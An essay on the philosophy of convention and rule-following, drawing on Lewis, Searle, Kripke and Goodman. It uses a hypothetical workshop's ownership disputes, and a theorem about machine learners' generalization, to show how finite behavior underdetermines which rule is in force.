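# Underdetermination of Conventional Rules by Finite Observed Behavior

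## Conventional rules, institutional facts and the cases they must cover

A conventional rule is in force because the members of a community follow it and expect one another to, though a different rule could have served the same purpose. Driving on the right is the standard example. Conventional rules also determine ownership, membership and permission, such as who owns a boat and who is only borrowing it, or whose signature on a club's cheque releases money. Most people learn these rules by watching what others do. But they only ever see finitely many cases, and several different rules can fit all of those cases yet give different results in the next one. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

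The problem is partly about learning and partly about conventions themselves, since there may not always be a right answer for the learner to find. Both parts require a fairly exact account of what a convention is.

### Lewis's definition of convention

Many regularities in behavior are not conventions. Everybody eats, sleeps and breathes, for example, but not by convention (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Convention*, 2007). A convention also does not need an agreement. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume described two people in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without promising each other anything.

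Most later writers start from the American philosopher David Lewis's analysis in his 1969 book *Convention*. Lewis begins with coordination problems, in which two or more people must each choose an action, all want their choices to fit together, and can make them fit in more than one way. One of his examples comes from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls used to cut out without warning after three minutes. To reconnect, one party had to ring back while the other waited. Residents settled into a practice in which the original caller rang back and the other person waited. It would have worked almost as well for the called party to ring back, or the older of the two, or the one whose name came first in the alphabet.

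The Oberlin practice is an equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no one could have done better by acting differently, given what everyone else did. A caller who waits instead of ringing back stays disconnected. Several equilibria were possible in the town. Lepore and Stone stress in *David Lewis on Convention* that people's interests do not determine which one they follow, so their expectations about one another must.

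Lewis's full definition concerns a regularity in the behavior of some population whenever its members are in a certain recurring situation. In Oberlin the population is the residents, the situation is a call that has cut out, and the regularity is that the original caller rings back. Such a regularity is a convention when five conditions hold in every instance of the situation:

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
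2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform. The person who waits by the telephone expects it to ring.
3. People have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Both parties want the call back, and neither minds much who dials.
4. Everyone wants all to conform, on condition that all, or all but one, do so. The preference depends on what the others do.
5. Some other regularity, incompatible with the actual one, could have taken its place. People would have wanted everyone to follow that one if nearly everyone had been following it.

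Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. His final version allows occasional exceptions. Sillari (2013) explains in *Rule-Following as Coordination* that a rule is not a convention by Lewis's definition if its penalties are so heavy that people obey it whatever others do.

Ownership fits the definition imperfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by the economist Robert Sugden, based on people who follow the rule "if you already hold the thing, fight for it; if you do not, give way". Nobody gains by breaking this rule alone, so it is an equilibrium. But a person who holds something does not want others to follow the rule in full. That person would prefer others to give way even when those others are the holders, so condition 4 fails. Sugden and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf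 repaired the analysis by, in effect, deleting that condition. The looser notion of a conventional rule, which requires only that people follow the rule, expect one another to, and could have had another, covers ownership.

When someone walks off with another person's tool, onlookers not only revise their predictions but also object. Guala observes in *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions* that the expectations in Lewis's definition concern what people will do, not what they ought to do. Lewis held that conventions tend to become norms, because someone who breaks one acts against the preferences of people who had reason to rely on it, and is usually reproached. Critics such as the philosopher Margaret Gilbert answer that a tendency is too weak, and that the "ought" belongs to the convention itself. The dispute matters to a person learning rules from behavior because protests and apologies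 are also evidence about the rule.

### Institutional facts

Lewis thought that a settled division of land, in which each person uses one portion and keeps off the rest, could be a convention, but he declined to call the portions property. A squatter may have exclusive use of a field by convention without owning it, because someone else can lawfully have the police remove the squatter. Ownership is a status whose claims depend on more than who occupies the field.

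The usual formula for such statuses comes from the philosopher John Searle. *What Is an Institution?* (Searle, 2007) defines an institution as a collectively accepted system of rules that enables people to create institutional facts. The rules typically have the form "X counts as Y in C", where X is a thing, person or event, Y is a status, and C is the context. For example, putting the ball in the net counts as scoring a goal in a game of football. The status lets X do something that its physical structure alone would not. An institutional fact is a fact that holds because a community recognizes it under its rules. *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle, 2003) contrasts the planet Earth, which exists whether or not anybody has institutions, with the state of Utah, which depends on them. Membership and authorization fit the same pattern. Paying dues may count as belonging to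 a club, and the chair's signature may count as the club's consent.

*Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) splits the formula into two rules. A base rule specifies the conditions for having a status, and a status rule specifies what the status permits or requires. In medieval Finland, the base rule for money was that squirrel pelts are money, and the status rule was that money is a medium of exchange. The division helps with unfamiliar cases, because people may agree entirely about what an owner can do and still disagree about who the owner is.

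The same two philosophers connect Searle's rules to Lewis's equilibria through a fable. In Guala and Hindriks (2014), in *A Unified Social Ontology*, two peoples, named after the Nuer and the Dinka of East Africa, graze cattle on opposite banks of a river until the river dries up. Now either side can graze any plot. For each plot the payoffs are as follows, with the Nuer's first:

| | Dinka graze | Dinka stay off |
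|---|---|---|
| **Nuer graze** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Nuer stay off** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both graze, they fight and get nothing. The two equilibria are the cells in which one side grazes and the other stays off, but the table favors neither side. If each tossed its own coin, the four cells would be equally likely and each side would average 1. In the story, both instead use the old river bed as a boundary, with the Nuer grazing north of it and the Dinka south. If the river bed divides the plots equally, each people averages 1.5. Neither gains by cheating, since a Nuer herder who grazes a southern plot while the Dinka are using it gets 0 instead of 1.

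An outsider watching the valley sees a stable pattern, the equilibrium, while a herder sees a rule about where to graze. On this view, institutions are rules that describe equilibria and help people keep to them, and a word such as "property" is a convenient label for the whole arrangement. Whether all of Searle's rules reduce to this simpler kind is contested, but the problem of unseen cases arises either way. Guala and Hindriks also point out that the herders could have used many other signals, such as the weather or the day of the week. The herders settled on the river bed because history had made it conspicuous.

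Even when rules are written down, someone who wants to know which rule is in force has to look at what people do. Hindriks and Guala mention a French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers and was still formally in place in 2010, when ten ministers proposed to repeal it. On North American roads with a limit of 65 miles an hour, many drivers go up to 75, and the police have little reason to stop them. *Institutions and their strength* treats such a gap between the official standard and regular behavior as the mark of a weak institution. The evidence for which rule is in force is therefore still a finite record of behavior.

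### The workshop

In a hypothetical shared workshop, members pay dues and keep their own tools on common racks. A register by the door lists each tool and its owner. An observer has watched 200 disputes over tools. In each dispute, the members ended up treating one person as the owner. That person was always listed in the register as the tool's owner, had painted their name on the tool, had brought it in, and paid dues.

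The observer could sum up the record in any of three base rules:

- **Register rule:** a tool belongs to the person whose name stands against it in the register.
- **Name rule:** a tool belongs to the person whose name is on it in paint.
- **Bringer rule:** a tool belongs to the person who brought it into the workshop.

The status rule is always that the owner may take the tool home, lend it or refuse to lend it. The three base rules agree on all 200 disputes but differ in extension, which is the full set of cases, seen and unseen, to which a rule or term applies. Three new cases show the difference.

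*A tool sold but not repainted.* Ana sells her plane to Ben. They update the register but leave the paint on the handle unchanged. The plane is now Ben's under the register rule but still Ana's under the name rule and the bringer rule. If they had also forgotten to update the register, all three rules would give the plane to Ana, but many members would probably still think that Ben, who paid for it, owns it, so the rule in force may be one the observer has not thought of.

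*A design file on the shared computer.* Chen draws a template for chair legs on the workshop's computer, and Dana wants to sell copies of it. The register has no line for files, there is no handle to paint, and nobody carried the file through the door, so none of the three rules identifies an owner. It is unclear whether the file therefore belongs to nobody, in which case Dana may sell copies, or whether the rules do not cover files, in which case the question of ownership is open. Someone would have to extend one of the rules before it could identify an owner, for instance by treating the author's name in the file's properties as a kind of paint.

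*A tool claimed by a guest who pays no dues.* Eli, a guest, brings in a clamp with "Eli" painted on it, and a member says that it now belongs to the workshop. Only members can make entries in the register, so the register rule assigns no owner. The name rule and the bringer rule make Eli the owner if they cover guests. The record doesn't settle whether they do, because it fits equally well with versions of both rules that apply only to members. In Searle's terms, the doubt is about C, the context, more than about X.

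| New case | Register rule | Name rule | Bringer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane sold, register changed, not repainted | Ben | Ana | Ana |
| Design file on the shared computer | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Clamp claimed by a guest who pays no dues | No answer | Eli, if the rule covers guests | Eli, if the rule covers guests |

A sensible newcomer could believe any of these rules. They don't rely on the artificial constructions that philosophers call "quus" and "grue", which match addition and the color green on the cases so far but differ from them on later ones.

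Lewis noticed the same difficulty in the telephone example. Suppose that yesterday you rang a friend, the line went dead, and you rang back. Today the friend rings you and the line goes dead again. Following precedent could mean that you ring back, or that the original caller does. Lewis held that every precedent allows innumerable analogies, and that people manage because they mostly notice the same few. He added that varied precedents help, because once there are cases with different original callers, "you ring back" no longer fits them all. The 200 disputes lack that variety. Another 200 in which register, paint and bringer all indicated the same person would not help the observer tell which of the three the rule depends on.

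### How the boundary differs from that between gold and iron

Finite evidence also leaves room for rival theories about metals, but the workshop case differs in what makes a verdict true. An atom of gold has 79 protons and an atom of iron has 26, and this was so before anyone had heard of protons. If everyone in a town took iron pyrites for gold, they would all be mistaken. The word "gold" was chosen by convention, but given its meaning, whether it applies to a nugget depends on what the nugget is made of. A word can even apply correctly beyond what its user can check. Jackman's *Convention and Language* discusses the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who could not tell a beech from an elm, but whose word "beech" still had all beech trees as its extension. Putnam could rely on other speakers who knew the difference.

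Squirrel pelts were money in medieval Finland because people there accepted them as money, and no examination of a pelt could have shown them to be wrong. According to Hindriks and Guala, a thing counts as money if and only if the community accepts it as money, and it is money under the same condition. The community's acceptance is part of what makes it true that something is money.

Institutional facts such as ownership are still facts, not matters of opinion, and Ben can be wrong about whether he owns the plane. If the register rule is in force, even the whole workshop can be wrong about a particular tool, for example because someone wrote two names on the wrong lines and nobody noticed. The members accept a general rule, and that rule together with the entries determines whose tool it is.

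The difficulty arises in cases that nobody had in mind when accepting the rule. A chemist can test an unfamiliar lump of metal to learn what it is, which was already settled before the test, but no test of the design file will reveal its owner. Ownership depends on what rule the members have accepted so far and whether it covers files. The rule may cover them, and the observer has not seen enough to tell. Or nothing the members have accepted may settle the matter. The case is then indeterminate, meaning that no fact, known or unknown, makes one verdict correct until the members adopt something further or a recognized adjudicator, someone whose ruling they treat as final, decides it. The observer cannot tell these possibilities apart by rereading the 200 disputes, because the disputes are the same in both.

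What could make one way of continuing a finite record the correct one, and how much of that can a newcomer, or a machine trained on the record, learn from the record alone?

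## The argument that finite behavior fits many rules

The 200 disputes in the workshop fit the register rule, the name rule and the bringer rule equally well. Every finite record leaves a choice of this kind open, and the argument for that has four steps:

1. Observed behavior is finite. However long the observer stays, they will have watched only some definite number of disputes.
2. A rule covers cases beyond the observed ones. The register rule assigns an owner to every tool in the register, including tools that nobody has quarrelled over yet.
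3. For any finite record, at least two rules match every case in it and disagree about some further case.
4. The record alone therefore does not select the rule.

A short construction proves step 3. We can turn any rule that matches the record into a different rule that matches it equally well by reversing its verdict on one case outside the record. This requires one unseen case with two possible verdicts, so it fails only when the record already contains every case, as when someone has tried each of three keys in each of three locks.

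The construction also relies on counting any assignment of verdicts to cases as a rule, however odd. Most replies to the argument are attempts to justify excluding the odd ones.

### Quus, grue and a rule that changes in 2027

The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known example in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. Kripke imagines a sceptic who replies that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, called quus, so that the answer in keeping with your past use is 5. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, defines quus as follows:

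x ⊕ y = x + y, if both x and y are less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have done fits both functions. You meant to go on applying the same function as before, but, as Kripke asks, "who is to say what function this was?" The argument doesn't depend on the number 57. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) points out that nobody has added more than finitely many numbers, so for each person some number could be used instead.

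Nelson Goodman, another American philosopher, had made a similar point about predictions in the 1950s. An object is grue if and only if either someone observes it before a date t and it is green, or nobody observes it before t and it is blue. No emerald has to change color to be grue. One that miners dig up before t is grue because it is green, and one that stays underground until after t is grue only if it is blue. If t is January 1, 2036, every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colors for the first emerald that miners dig up after t.

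The workshop has its own version, which can go by the name of the 2027 rule:

- **2027 rule:** until the end of 2026 a tool belongs to the person registered as its owner, and from January 1, 2027 it belongs to whoever is holding it.

All 200 disputes took place before 2027, so this rule fits them too. If Fay borrows Ana's registered saw at Christmas 2026 and still has it in January, the saw belongs to Ana under the register rule but to Fay under the 2027 rule.

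A rule like this is bent, meaning that it fits the observed cases but changes in an artificial way beyond them. Philosophers also call such rules gerrymandered or grue-like. A straight rule continues in the same way. The name rule and the bringer rule are as straight as the register rule, so an observer who found a good reason to ignore every bent rule would still have three rules to choose from.

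### Counting the extensions

Suppose ten more disputes arise next year, and the only question in each is whether the registered person owns the tool. Each dispute has two possible verdicts, so the ten together can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Adding any of these to the 200 known verdicts gives an extension that fits the record. The register rule gives the extension in which all ten verdicts are yes. The 2027 rule gives a yes only where the registered person also has the tool in hand. Many of the other extensions have no simple description, but each can be specified by a list, such as "the registered person owns the tool except in the third, seventh and eighth disputes". If any one of 30 members could be named the owner in each dispute, there would be 30¹⁰ extensions, or about 590 trillion.

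The even split among the 1,024 extensions is more troubling than their number. For each of the ten disputes, the verdict is yes under 512 extensions and no under the other 512. The first verdict eliminates half of them, and the remaining 512 split evenly on the second dispute. After nine verdicts, two extensions remain, one with a yes for the tenth dispute and one with a no. A learner that gives every extension equal weight therefore learns nothing about the next case from the earlier ones, no matter how many it has seen. To learn anything, it must favor some extensions over others before it looks at the record, and the number of cases it then needs depends on which ones it favors.

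### Induction, vagueness and scepticism about meaning

Hume argued that logic gives no reason to expect the future to resemble the past, and that people expect it to out of habit. The argument from finite behavior would hold even if Hume's doubt were resolved. If the workshop's members were guaranteed to carry on exactly as before, the observer still wouldn't know whether "as before" meant going by the register or by the paint. Goodman pressed this point against Hume's appeal to habit. Every emerald observed so far has been grue as well as green, yet people form a habit of expecting green emeralds but not grue ones. The argument also applies to unobserved cases in the past, such as a dispute last March that the observer missed.

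Underdetermination is also different from vagueness. A term is vague when clear cases shade into unclear ones along a scale. For example, if a tool becomes common property after being left unclaimed for "long enough", three days is too short and ten years is enough, but the members will hesitate somewhere in between. Ana's unrepainted plane is not a borderline case of this kind. The register rule and the name rule give different verdicts on it, but both verdicts are clear. Quus also has a sharp boundary. Even if the members replaced every vague phrase in their rules with an exact number of days, the observer would still face 1,024 extensions.

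Kripke's sceptic draws a much stronger conclusion than the argument from finite behavior supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the sceptic allows the speaker a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about their own mind and behavior. The sceptic concludes that if nothing singles out plus even then, there is no fact about which function the speaker meant. Most commentators, though not all, therefore do not read this as an ordinary doubt about what people can know. Kripke himself called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and looked for a way to accept the sceptic's reasoning without accepting that conclusion. The observer in the workshop, by contrast, has too little evidence. There may be a fact about which rule the members follow, for instance because they voted for the register rule at a meeting before the observer arrived,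 but the 200 disputes would not reveal it.

### Adding what people would do

Past behavior is finite, but people are also disposed to act in certain ways in situations that have never come up, just as a glass that nobody drops is still fragile. Dispositionalism appeals to these dispositions to answer the sceptic. On the simplest version, a person means plus if they are disposed to answer addition questions with the sum. Applied to the workshop, the view is that the rule in force is the one the members would apply if a dispute arose.

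Kripke objected that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before reading them out, so nobody is disposed to give any answer about them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers, and then the speaker's dispositions fit both functions. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also reach beyond anything that will happen. A glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri with its physical makeup unchanged, while a person who could add numbers of any length might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain, that person might also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but nobody would count this as a talent they have now. *Rule-following and finitude* treats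 Kripke's objection as convincingly established against dispositionalism and argues that it also constrains other accounts of meaning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a further objection with a woman who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means, then she means a function other than addition, and 28 is correct rather than a mistake. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 to count only stable dispositions in normal conditions, when the person is sober, rested and clearheaded. The encyclopedia's reply is that someone could be perfectly clearheaded, mean a quus-like function, and answer wrongly by giving the sum. To exclude that possibility, the description of normal conditions would have to mention what the person means, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

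The finitude objection is weaker in the workshop than in arithmetic, because disputes over tools don't become too large for anyone to comprehend, as numbers can. If the observer described Ana's unrepainted plane to the members over lunch, most of them would have a view within a minute, and their answers could eliminate the name rule and the 2027 rule. But each answer is one more observed case, and the observer can ask only finitely many questions. The members may also have no settled disposition about Chen's design file, or their dispositions may differ.

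The objection from mistakes is harder to dismiss. It holds that the whole workshop can be wrong about a particular tool, which would be impossible if the rule were whatever the members would do. Someone who thinks such mistakes are possible needs a way to distinguish the rule the members accept from what they would do in a particular case.

### Preferring the simpler rule

A learner who prefers the simplest rule that fits might choose the register rule over the 2027 rule, which needs an extra clause. Goodman answered that a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to state it. Something is "bleen" if it is observed before t and is blue, or is not observed before t and is green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" the complicated word, since it means "grue if observed before t, and otherwise bleen".

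The same construction works with owners. Let a tool's "regholder" be the registered person before 2027 and the person holding it from then on, and let its "holdreg" be the person holding it before 2027 and the registered person from then on. The 2027 rule can then be stated without a date, as the rule that a tool belongs to its regholder. The register rule now needs a date, because it assigns the tool to the regholder until the end of 2026 and to the holdreg afterwards.

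This symmetry is less complete than it looks. Norton (2006), in *How the formal equivalence of grue and green defeats what is new*, argues that in ordinary circumstances some facts distinguish a normal description from its grue-like twin, and that a theory of induction can use them. Goodman's argument then defeats only theories that cannot use such facts, such as one that merely counts favorable instances. The workshop contains such facts. A member can find out who is registered by reading a page, but must also know the date to find the regholder. Members have also made no preparations for a widespread change of ownership on New Year's Day.

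These facts give the observer good reason to discount the 2027 rule. They don't justify ignoring every rule that contains a date, because institutions often use dates, as when a lease expires or a new law comes into force on a fixed day. They also don't help the observer choose among the three original rules, none of which is obviously simpler than the other two.

Kripke and the philosopher Crispin Wright raised a separate objection to simplicity, that people know what they mean by "plus" without inferring it from their own past behavior. This counts against simplicity as an account of how speakers know their own meaning, but not against its use by an outsider who must infer the rule from behavior alone. Lewis proposed that adding really is more alike from case to case than quadding is, whatever language one speaks. If he was right, the preference for straight rules rests on more than habits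 of speech.

### Entrenchment

Goodman's own solution was to look at the history of the words. People have used "green" in many predictions that came true, and have hardly ever used "grue" in one. He called words like "green" entrenched, and held that entrenchment is what makes a word fit for use in predictions. People have long used "registered owner" to settle disputes over land, cars and ships, but have never used "regholder" to settle one.

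Entrenchment is a better guide to conventions than to emeralds. It describes which words people rely on, and the color of emeralds doesn't depend on the history of English. But the members who will decide the next dispute about a convention grew up with much the same words as the observer and find the same cases similar, so a guess based on those words has a fair chance of matching their verdict. The philosopher W. V. Quine made a similar point about learning words from examples, which works because one person's sense of similarity is close enough to another's.

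That advantage depends on a shared history. A visitor from a community that had never kept registers might find it natural to go by the paint. Even for a local, "registered", "painted" and "brought in" are all old and familiar words, so entrenchment rules out the 2027 rule but not the other three.

### A theorem about which learners finite experience can fix

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) presents a mathematical result that approaches the problem through what a learner can take into account. The learners it studies receive a string of symbols one at a time and must answer. A learner's "situation" is everything its next action depends on. A quantity in the situation is a "coordinate" if longer inputs keep giving it new values, as with a position, a count or a time. It is a "coincidence" if it records only whether two things match, so it has the same two possible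 values however long the input is.

Their example is reversing a string. One learner stores each symbol by its position. If it has trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, position 41 is new to it, and nothing in its training determines what it does there. Another learner raises a counter by one for each symbol it reads and lowers it by one for each symbol it outputs. It doesn't use the counter's value directly, but only retrieves the symbol it read the last time the counter had the same value. This learner can be in only eight situations, and it encounters all of them on strings of length 2.

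The theorem has two parts:

- If a learner reads a coordinate while it answers, then for every training size N it has a twin that behaves identically in every situation the training inputs produce and answers differently on some longer input.
- If a learner reads only coincidences, the present symbol, and states and records drawn from finite sets, then for every task there is a size N_teach with the following property: any such learner that is correct on all inputs up to N_teach is correct on every input its memory can hold.

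The proof of the first part repeats the quus construction. The twin gives the same answers as the learner except where the coordinate takes a value that training never produced. The second part is a counting argument. With S possible situations and A possible actions, there are at most Aˢ complete tables of what to do, so eight situations and two actions allow 256. Each wrong table gives a wrong answer on some input of finite length, and N_teach is the greatest of these lengths. A learner that is still correct at N_teach cannot be using any of the wrong tables.

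N_teach can be large, because a learner with spare memory can count its inputs and change its answers once the count passes a certain point. He and Wu show that if the correct procedure needs k internal states and the learner has K, then N_teach is at least K/k, rounded down, minus 1. For a two-state procedure and a learner with 200 states, N_teach is at least 99. In their experiments, machines trained on binary addition with inputs of up to ten symbols also learned a quus, a rule that agreed with addition on the training sums but differed from it on longer ones. When the training inputs went up to twenty symbols, the difference almost disappeared, and the machines got at least 99.2% of sums of two 100-bit numbers exactly right.

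The paper also describes a test for whether a learner reads a coordinate, which is to shift the coordinate by a fixed amount, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answers change. String-reversing machines given a step count changed at most 0.05% of their answers under the shift and were still exact at length 500. Machines doing modular arithmetic with the same step count changed 33 to 55% of their answers, and their accuracy fell to between 29 and 67% at length 500. An observer could run the same test on a model of the workshop by moving an old dispute from 2025 to 2028 and checking whether the predicted owner changes.

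### Whether institutional rules meet the assumptions

The positive half of the theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, correct answers on all inputs up to N_teach, and inputs that fit within the learner's memory. Many institutional rules can meet the first assumption even though they mention dates and places, because they don't need an open-ended coordinate. "Whoever registered first" requires only a comparison between two entries, and "Paid up within the last 30 days" requires a counter that stops at 31. Neither is strictly a match between two events, but the proof requires only that the number of situations be finite.

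A rule that changes on a fixed calendar date is harder to deal with. A learner that cannot read the calendar cannot adopt the 2027 rule, but it also cannot learn a real reform that takes effect in 2027. With access to the calendar, a learner can represent both the reform and its absence, and the disputes up to December 2026 fit both. If the members voted in November to give every tool to its holder from January, the evidence for the reform is in the minutes of that meeting rather than in the disputes.

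The theorem's requirement of correct answers on all inputs up to a certain size is a bigger problem in the workshop than dates are. The register, name and bringer rules depend on whether the claimant's name matches the one in the register, the one painted on the handle, or that of the person who brought the tool in. Three yes-or-no matches give only eight possible situations, but the winners of the 200 disputes were all in the situation yes, yes, yes. If each tool has one entry, one painted name and one bringer, the losers were all in the situation no, no, no. The six mixed situations never came up, and there are 2⁶ = 64 ways of filling them in, or fewer if every tool must have exactly one owner. The theorem doesn't rule out any of these, because it applies only to records that include the mixed cases.

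He and Wu also assume that every input has a correct answer for the learner to match. Addition and string reversal do have a correct answer for inputs of every length. But Chen's design file may have no owner under any rule the members have accepted so far, in which case there is not yet a correct answer for a learner to match.

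## What could make one continuation of a convention correct

The observer cannot tell from the 200 disputes who owns Chen's design file. If the members voted years ago that a file belongs to whoever drew it, and the minutes still exist, the case is only underdetermined. The file is Chen's, and anyone who reads the minutes can find that out.

If there was no vote, and nothing else the members have done, said or thought bears on files, the case is also indeterminate. Someone could search every drawer and read every mind in the workshop without finding an owner. More evidence can resolve underdetermination, but indeterminacy ends only if the members decide something or change what they do.

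Deciding whether a convention has a correct continuation requires an account of what would make one correct. Lewis appealed to rules that extend the observed behavior in a straight way, and Kripke appealed to the agreement of a community. Some sociologists deny that anything makes a continuation correct before people accept it.

### Sentences that nobody will ever use

Lewis's theory of language faces this problem. In the theory, a language assigns to each sentence the conditions under which it is true. A population speaks a language if its members have a convention of being truthful and trusting in it, meaning they avoid saying sentences that are false in that language and expect others to do the same. But as Lewis (1992) points out in *Meaning Without Use*, people use only a tiny part of any language. Nearly all of the infinitely many sentences of English are more than a million words long,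 and nobody will ever say them.

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer objected that more than one language then satisfies the definition. One of Lewis's examples illustrates this by adding a rule to a normal grammar for English. Under the rule, any string of words that contains "cabbage" more than forty times is a sentence meaning that God is great. The resulting language, which we can call Cabbage English, differs from English only in expressions that nobody uses. Since English speakers never use these expressions, they never use them falsely. They are therefore as truthful and trusting in Cabbage English as in English, so the convention does not distinguish the two languages.

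Lewis's first reply was to make trust a matter of degree. People trust in a language with respect to a sentence S if they would treat an utterance of S as evidence that S is true in that language. This means that the following ratio is greater than one:

P(someone says S, given that S is true) / P(someone says S, given that S is false)

If a neighbor is a hundred times more likely to say "the shop is shut" when it is shut than when it is open, the ratio of the two probabilities is 100. This ratio can exceed one even when both probabilities are tiny, so it seemed to work for sentences that nobody expects to hear. The philosopher John Hawthorne objected that for some sentences both probabilities are exactly zero, which leaves the ratio undefined. Lewis disagreed, arguing that people would rather bet on someone uttering a particular thousand-word sentence than a particular million-word one,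 which would make no sense if each sentence had zero probability.

Lewis gave up the reply anyway, for a different reason. Anyone who heard an extremely long and tangled sentence would assume that the speaker was trying to win a bet, set a record or hold up a debate, and would not take the utterance as evidence that the sentence was true. The ratio is therefore close to one for both English and Cabbage English.

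### Extrapolation along straight rules

Lewis finally settled on an obvious answer that Kripke's sceptic had earlier scared both him and Hawthorne away from. Use determines the meanings of the sentences people use, those meanings determine a grammar, and the grammar determines the meanings of all the other sentences. The sceptic objects that many grammars fit the sentences people use. Lewis agreed, but denied that these grammars are on equal terms. Any grammar that a linguist would actually propose is straight, while the cabbage grammar is bent. People can easily tell straight grammars from bent ones, and extrapolating just means going on by the same straight rules.

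Lewis could not define a straight rule as one that is short and simple to state in our language, because on his account the meanings of our words depend on which rules are straight, so the definition would be circular. He treated the distinction between straight rules and others as basic instead. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, explains how such a distinction could affect what people mean. Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, and that being green is more natural than being grue. Someone who has seen many green emeralds may have enough evidence to believe that all emeralds are green, but would need more to reasonably believe that they are all grue. Interpreters should credit people with reasonable beliefs where they can, so they should take "green" to mean green.

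Weatherson adds that this kind of naturalness is probably not the kind that matters in physics. Colors play little part in the laws of nature, but people can reasonably generalize about them. If straightness is to help with conventions, people must also be able to generalize reasonably about registered owners.

Schiffer also asked what would follow if people had a grammar written into their brains and the grammar was bent in some way that had never shown up. Lewis thought straight extrapolation would still give the right answers, because otherwise anyone who extrapolated to answer a question about grammar would be engaged in "risky speculation about the secret workings of the brain".

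Suppose, similarly, that all the workshop's members had an unnoticed tendency to start, in January 2027, awarding tools to whoever is holding them. On Lewis's view, the register rule, if it was in force before, would still be the correct continuation, and in January they would all be making a mistake. This is plausible for the first few disputes. But if they carried on for years and came to expect it of one another, awarding tools to holders would have replaced going by the register as their convention. Straight extrapolation can determine what a convention requires only while people still have that convention.

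Lewis also allowed for mistakes in the record. Once someone has derived the rules from the used part of a language, they can use those rules to correct a few of the meanings in that part, as long as the corrections don't undermine the basis for the rules. Similarly, if one of the 200 disputes had been decided in favor of a passer-by with no connection to the tool, the other 199 would be good grounds for calling that verdict wrong. Lewis can therefore answer the objection from mistakes that was a problem for dispositionalism.

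### When straight rules disagree

All of this depends on Lewis's hope that all straight grammars that agree on the used part of a language will agree everywhere. He admits that there is no "ironclad guarantee" of this, but he is not worried, because the used part is large and varied.

The hope is more reasonable for grammar than for ownership. Rules that work for short sentences already cover the parts of a million-word sentence, which is made of familiar words joined in familiar ways, whereas a design file is not made of familiar tools. The workshop's record is also large but not varied.

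The register rule and the bringer rule are both straight, and they already give different results for Ana's unrepainted plane. They can also give different results for the design file, once people extend them to files. Suppose Chen drew the template while Dana was logged in, so the computer lists Dana as the file's owner. A member who is used to going by the register could treat this list as the register for files and conclude that the file is Dana's. A member who is used to asking who brought a thing in could conclude that it is Chen's, since it is on the computer only because of Chen. Neither has added an artificial exception. Someone else could hold, just as straightforwardly, that the rules are about tools and that files have no owner.

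This makes the file a hard case, meaning that straight rules that fit the whole record give different answers about it, so competent members may differ. Lewis's account provides a verdict only when all the straight rules that fit the record agree. He does mention that rules can be more or less bent, and perhaps the register rule is slightly straighter than the bringer rule. But it is hard to believe that Dana owns the file because a list of files resembles a list of tools slightly more than drawing something resembles carrying it through a door. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that even hard cases have right answers, on grounds that go beyond the straightness of rules. Unless there are some further grounds, the case is indeterminate.

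Keiser (2021), in *On Meaning Without Use*, argues that Lewis did not need the hope. Hawthorne had imagined two people whose languages agree on every sentence either could utter and differ only on longer ones. Their conversations would go smoothly, and Keiser concludes that the language they share is just the part on which they agree. This part includes every sentence they can produce and interpret, not only those they have said. A linguist may still prefer a grammar that generates longer sentences, since a rule capping their length would be artificial. But such a grammar is extrapolated from use, so use still indirectly determines what the longer sentences mean.

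On a similar view of the workshop, the shared rule would cover every case about which the members already have matching expectations, even if it has never come up. The plane may well be such a case, if nearly everyone would expect Ben to take it home. The file is not, so no shared rule covers it. One important difference from language is that Chen and Dana will encounter their disagreement as soon as Dana tries to sell a copy, while Hawthorne's two speakers never will, because neither can utter the sentences in question.

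### Agreement in the community

Kripke accepted the sceptic's point that no fact about a single person makes it true that they mean addition by "plus". He asked instead when other people are entitled to say that someone means addition. They count someone as an adder if that person's answers agree with theirs in enough cases, and they correct answers that deviate. Workshop members could likewise correct a newcomer who kept awarding tools to whoever had touched them last.

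This explains how an individual can be wrong, but it is less clear how it helps with the community as a whole. Simon Blackburn wrote, in a passage Sillari quotes, that the community is "as much at a loss to identify the fugitive fact as the individual ...". Its members together have settled only finitely many disputes. If the register rule and the bringer rule both fit what one member has seen of the 200, pooling the memories of all 30 members will not rule out either one.

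Adding what the community would say about new cases does not help much. Paul Boghossian criticized this communal version of dispositionalism, and Kripke acknowledged that at least some of the objections to the individual version would also apply to it. The objection from mistakes applies unchanged.

Appealing to agreement with the community's practice may also be circular. Suppose someone argues that the plane is Ben's because this verdict agrees with the practice. Whether it agrees depends on how the practice applies to a plane that someone has sold without repainting it, which is what the appeal was supposed to explain. A member who goes by the bringer rule can cite the same record to claim that the practice favors Ana.

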